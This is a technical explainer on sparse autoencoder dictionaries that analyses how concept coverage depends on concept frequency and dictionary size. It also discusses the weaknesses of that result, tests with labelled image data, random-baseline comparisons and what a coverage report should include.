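On the four lists of elements, cities, animals and foods, coverage rose with dictionary size. It also depended heavily on how common a concept was in the training text. Frequently mentioned elements almost always had a feature, while elements that were rare or absent did not.

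For each of three dictionaries, Templeton and colleagues plotted the chance that a concept had a feature against the concept's frequency in text similar to the autoencoder's training data. On a logarithmic frequency scale, the plot resembles an S-curve, low for rare concepts and levelling off for common ones. The threshold frequency, above which a concept was more likely than not to have a feature, was similar in all four categories. In each dictionary, it was slightly below one divided by the number of alive features.

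| Dictionary | Alive features | One over that number | Mentions per billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1M | about 1.0 million | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 1,000 |
| 4M | about 2.7 million | 3.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 370 |
| 34M | about 12 million | 8.3 × 10⁻⁸ | 83 |

When the researchers rescaled frequency by the number of alive features, the curves for the three dictionaries approximately overlapped. A logistic model expresses this as

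$$P(\text{covered})=\frac{1}{1+\exp\!\left(-\beta\,\log_{10}\dfrac{F N}{c}\right)},$$

where $F$ is the concept's frequency per token, $N$ is the number of alive features, $\beta$ sets how steep the curve is, and $c$ is a constant slightly below 1. Coverage is 50% when $FN=c$.

For example, with $c=1$ and an invented slope of $\beta=3$, a city mentioned 200 times per billion tokens would have an 11% chance of having a feature in the 1M dictionary, 31% in the 4M and 76% in the 34M.

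The model can also estimate how large a dictionary must be to have a feature for a given concept. If a concept appears once in a billion tokens, $F$ is $10^{-9}$, so $N$ has to be about a billion for $FN$ to reach 1. Templeton and colleagues used this reasoning to conclude that a dictionary would need on the order of a billion alive features to have one for such a concept. A dictionary of that size would still have only about a 50% chance of having the feature. With the invented slope, a 95% chance would require nearly ten billion alive features.

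They also considered how much training text this would require. If an autoencoder needs a fixed number of examples to learn a concept, the amount of text grows in proportion to the number of features. Training compute grows with the number of features multiplied by the number of training steps. Going from 12 million alive features to a billion is an 83-fold increase, and if the number of training steps grew by the same factor, training would take about 6,900 times as much compute.

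The researchers speculate that the pattern may come from Zipf's law, by which the $n$th most common item in a population is roughly $1/n$ times as common as the first. If dictionaries learned concepts roughly in order of frequency, one with ten times as many features would reach concepts ten times as rare. This would explain why the threshold falls as the dictionary grows, but not why it is so close to one over the number of alive features.

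### Weaknesses in the frequency result

The word search behind the frequencies overcounts ambiguous names such as "lead". It probably also undercounts many other concepts, because it requires a space on each side of the name and so misses "Lisbon" followed by a comma. It also misses paraphrases such as "the Portuguese capital". If the search found only half of all mentions, the true thresholds would be twice as high, which would put them above one over the number of alive features instead of slightly below it. Such an undercount would shift all three curves equally, so how the threshold changes with dictionary size is more reliable than its exact position.

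The number of alive features is also uncertain, particularly in the largest dictionary, because the count comes from a sample of only 10 million tokens. A concept at the 34M dictionary's threshold would appear 0.83 times on average in such a sample, and would have a 44% chance of not appearing at all. Some working features for rare concepts may therefore have counted as dead. A larger sample would probably raise the count more for the 34M dictionary than for the 1M, and the curves might then overlap less well.

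The autoencoders' training text closely resembled Claude 3 Sonnet's own, so a concept that was rare for the autoencoder was also rare for the model, which may have represented it only weakly. Templeton and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell which frequency matters. A researcher could test this by training a second autoencoder on the same model, with extra text about rare elements. If coverage of those elements rose, the autoencoder's data would be at least partly responsible. This matters in practice because adding text about a chosen subject takes much less compute than training a dictionary with a billion features.

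Results from artificial data also cast doubt on whether the rule holds in general. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) created vectors from 3,200 known features, with frequencies spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from about 3 in a million to 6 in a hundred. They trained four types of autoencoder, each with a dictionary of 3,200 features, enough to represent every true one.

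About 54% of the true features were more frequent than one in 3,200. If the threshold from 2024 applied here, the autoencoders should have recovered roughly that share. The TopK type recovered 43%, and the other three recovered only 7% to 9%. They found almost only the most frequent features. Yet all four explained about 71% of the variance, slightly more than the minimum reported for the 2024 dictionaries.

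Unlike real concepts, the artificial features occurred independently of one another, and none of the four autoencoders was the plain ReLU type that Anthropic used. The researchers also measured whether a dictionary direction matched a true one, which is a different criterion from centrality. Still, the experiment supports the finding that autoencoders favour frequent features, and it shows that a dictionary with enough features can fail to represent the rare ones. The estimate of a billion features extrapolates a trend across a 12-fold range in dictionary size by another factor of 83.

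### Comparing two dictionaries

Researchers comparing two dictionaries should use the same concepts, prompts and raters for both, then examine the concepts on which the results differ. For example, a researcher might test 100 cities.

| | Larger: covered | Larger: not covered | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Smaller: covered** | 50 | 4 | 54 |
| **Smaller: not covered** | 14 | 32 | 46 |
| **Total** | 64 | 36 | 100 |

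Coverage is 54% in the smaller dictionary and 64% in the larger one. If each dictionary had been tested on a separate set of 100 cities, a gap at least this large would arise about 15% of the time even with no real difference. But both were tested on the same 100 cities, so the 82 cities with matching results provide no evidence of a difference. Of the other 18, the larger dictionary covers 14 and the smaller covers 4. A split at least that uneven would occur only about 3% of the time if each of the 18 were equally likely to be covered by either dictionary. The estimated difference is 10 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 8.

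Rating errors tend to make dictionaries look more alike. With $f$ at 14% and $d$ at 95%, the observed gap in coverage is 81% of the true gap. Dictionaries with true coverage of 10% and 90% would appear to have 22% and 87%. The distortion is larger for the dictionary with lower coverage, because more of its concepts have no feature and could pass by mistake.

Dictionaries may differ mainly on rare concepts, so a single coverage average depends on how many rare concepts the list contains. Reporting coverage separately for each frequency band avoids this problem. Comparing dictionaries by number of alive features as well as total size is also useful, since the 34M dictionary had only about four times as many alive features as the 4M dictionary.

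### Tests with labelled data

Researchers can use labelled examples instead of a rater. If people have already marked which images contain a giraffe, a researcher can check directly whether any feature fires on those images and not on others. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) give a reason to do this in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, which compared common interpretability measures for autoencoders trained on image models. The measures correlated neither with one another nor with a score that tested a language model's explanations, so none could substitute for the others.

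The closest published counterpart to a coverage test is in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026). Klotz, Dantas and colleagues trained autoencoders with 128 to 4,096 features on the outputs of two image models, CLIP and DINOv2. They used two collections of labelled images. CUB has labels for 312 bird attributes, such as breast colour, and COCO has labels for 80 types of object.

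For each concept, they looked for the feature whose firing best matched the labels, measured by F1. They also tried small groups of features, counting a group as active if any feature in it fired. To build a group, their method picks the best match, sets aside the labelled images it accounts for, and looks for another feature to match the rest. It stops when adding a feature no longer improves the score.

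This worked much better than taking the features with the best individual scores, which often duplicated each other. The table gives COCO results for Matryoshka autoencoders, which learn nested dictionaries, using up to ten features per concept. Each score is the average F1 over all concepts, minus the score of an untrained autoencoder.

| Features in the dictionary | Ten best individual matches | Group built step by step |
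|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.08 | 0.34 |
| 2,048 | 0.16 | 0.40 |

A score of 0.40 is an average of partial matches, not the share of concepts that the dictionary covers. Many mediocre matches could produce the same average as a mixture of excellent and useless ones. To calculate coverage, a researcher would have to choose a minimum score and count the concepts that reach it. F1 also penalises narrow features. A feature that fires only on Granny Smiths misses most apples and scores badly, though a rater would accept it as a subset. A rule based on precision, the share of a feature's activations that fall on the concept, would be closer to the centrality criterion.

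#### The untrained baseline

Klotz and colleagues subtracted an untrained autoencoder's score because larger dictionaries have more chances to match a label by accident. The untrained score rose steadily with the number of features for every combination of image collection and model. After subtraction, larger dictionaries didn't always score higher. With CLIP on the bird attributes, the scores of two of the four autoencoder types peaked at 512 and 256 features, respectively, and then declined.

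The same problem would be much worse for a precision rule in a dictionary of millions of features. Suppose that 1% of the labelled passages mention Lisbon, and that each of 12 million features fires on three passages at random. The chance that all three mention Lisbon is one in a million, so about 12 features would have perfect precision by luck. Such a test therefore needs a minimum number of activations and a second set of passages to confirm each match.

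The three-step test reduces this problem by limiting each concept to five features and requiring a sensible explanation for each feature. It doesn't eliminate the problem, because a larger dictionary still has more features that could fire strongly on the prompt for unrelated reasons.

#### Changes to a single attribute

A feature can also match the labels well because it responds to something that accompanies the concept. In one dictionary, the feature that best matched "sports ball" responded to tennis scenes, including one with no visible ball. To detect such cases, Klotz and colleagues used an image generator to edit photographs so that only one attribute or object changed. They kept 2,933 pairs of bird images and 2,534 pairs of COCO scenes.

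For COCO, each edit removed an object, and the score was the share of pairs in which the matched features switched off, minus the share in which they switched on. Untrained autoencoders scored close to zero. With CLIP, the match with the labels improved as dictionaries grew, then levelled off at around 512 to 1,024 features. Beyond that, three of the four types responded less reliably to the edits. Comparing dictionaries only by their match with the labels could therefore make a larger dictionary look as good or better when its features had become worse at tracking the objects themselves.

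#### Rare concepts and faulty labels

The frequency problem seems to affect images too. Very few of the photographs show birds with purple underparts, and none of the four images that most strongly activated the matched features showed one. The researchers attribute this to a lack of examples. A single case from a dictionary of 256 features doesn't establish a threshold, but it is consistent with the results for rare chemical elements.

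Human labelling errors lower a dictionary's score even when its features are right. For striped breasts, one of the four strongest images was clearly mislabelled. For birds with orange upperparts, three of the four strongest images had negative labels, but those labels were correct because the orange was on the underside. The features had captured the colour but not its location. Images with no label for a concept also can't be used to find a feature for it.

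A limited search found no publication from 2025 or 2026 that repeats the three-step test on open dictionaries. The frequency threshold is therefore based on three dictionaries for one layer of one proprietary model. Open dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B, which range from tens of thousands of features to about a million, would allow an independent test. If all their features were alive, the rule would put the threshold at about 15,000 mentions per billion tokens for a dictionary of 65,536 features and about 1,000 for one with a million.

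### Random baselines

A coverage figure doesn't show how much of the result comes from training the dictionary. Korznikov and colleagues addressed this for other measures by fixing parts of an autoencoder at random values and training the rest. Freezing the decoder leaves each feature with a random direction. Nearly freezing the decoder lets each direction turn by at most about 37 degrees. Freezing the encoder fixes the pattern that each feature responds to, so training can adjust only the decoder and how strong a match must be for the feature to fire.

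The table shows their results for one type of autoencoder, BatchTopK, with 73,728 features from the middle layers of Gemma 2 2B. Concept accuracy is how well the best single feature identifies things such as a profession or a programming language; guessing would be expected to score 0.50. The editing score measures whether changing features alters one fact about a subject without altering others.

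| Dictionary | Variance explained | Concept accuracy | Editing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Decoder nearly frozen | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Decoder frozen | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder frozen | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

A language model wrote explanations for 200 random features from each dictionary, and the explanations were tested on new text. The average score was 0.90 for the fully trained dictionary and 0.88 for the one with a nearly frozen decoder. Even with a frozen encoder, about 30% of features scored above 0.7.

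Korznikov and colleagues say the baselines match fully trained autoencoders, which slightly overstates their results. Their main comparison takes its concept accuracy score from the baseline with a frozen decoder (0.69, against 0.72 for the trained autoencoders) and its editing score from the one with a nearly frozen decoder (0.73 against 0.72). No single baseline in the table is that close on both. Across two models and three layers, the trained autoencoders were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons of concept accuracy and 20 of 30 comparisons of editing. But the gaps are small enough that a good score on these measures is weak evidence that training found meaningful features.

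They did not run the three-step test, which could give a different result. The explanations they quote from the baselines are broad, such as "terms related to measurements and quantities", and a score based on random text hardly penalises breadth. A rater looking for Lisbon would reject such an explanation. A random dictionary might therefore score well on interpretability and still have low coverage of cities, but this would need to be tested.

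The frozen encoder is the most relevant baseline for centrality, because it fixes what each feature responds to. A researcher can train one on the same text as the main dictionary and mix the explanations from both. If the main dictionary covers 60% of the cities and the baseline covers 15%, training the encoder probably accounts for most of the coverage. If the baseline covers 50%, the main dictionary's coverage is weak evidence of what the autoencoder learned. Korznikov and colleagues recommend repeating the comparison with several random seeds and reporting the gap for each measure separately.

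### What to report with a coverage figure

Two coverage figures are comparable only if the tests behind them were similar. A report should include at least the following.

| Part of the test | What to state |
|---|---|
| Concepts | The full list, how the researcher chose it, and coverage by frequency band |
| Frequency | The corpus, the search rule and known false matches |
| Dictionary | The model, layer, type of autoencoder, training text and seed |
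| Size | Total and alive features, with the number of tokens used to count them |
| Candidates | The exact prompts, the token, the ranking rule and the number of features per concept |
| Explanations | The explainer, its prompt, and the corpus and passages it received |
| Verdicts | The criterion, the number of raters, their agreement and the treatment of unclear cases |
| Errors | The rates of false acceptance and missed features, and how the researcher estimated them |
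| Result | The number of concepts covered, the total, the interval and the corrected figure |
| Baseline | Coverage for a random dictionary of the same size, under the same procedure |

The result can be reported in a few sentences, as in this invented example: "Of 150 cities, 81 had at least one central feature among the five most active, a coverage of 54% (95% Wilson interval 46–62%). Decoy shortlists passed 4% of the time, and we estimate that the test detects 90% of cities with a central feature. Correcting for both gives a coverage of 58%. A dictionary of the same size with a frozen encoder covered 5%."
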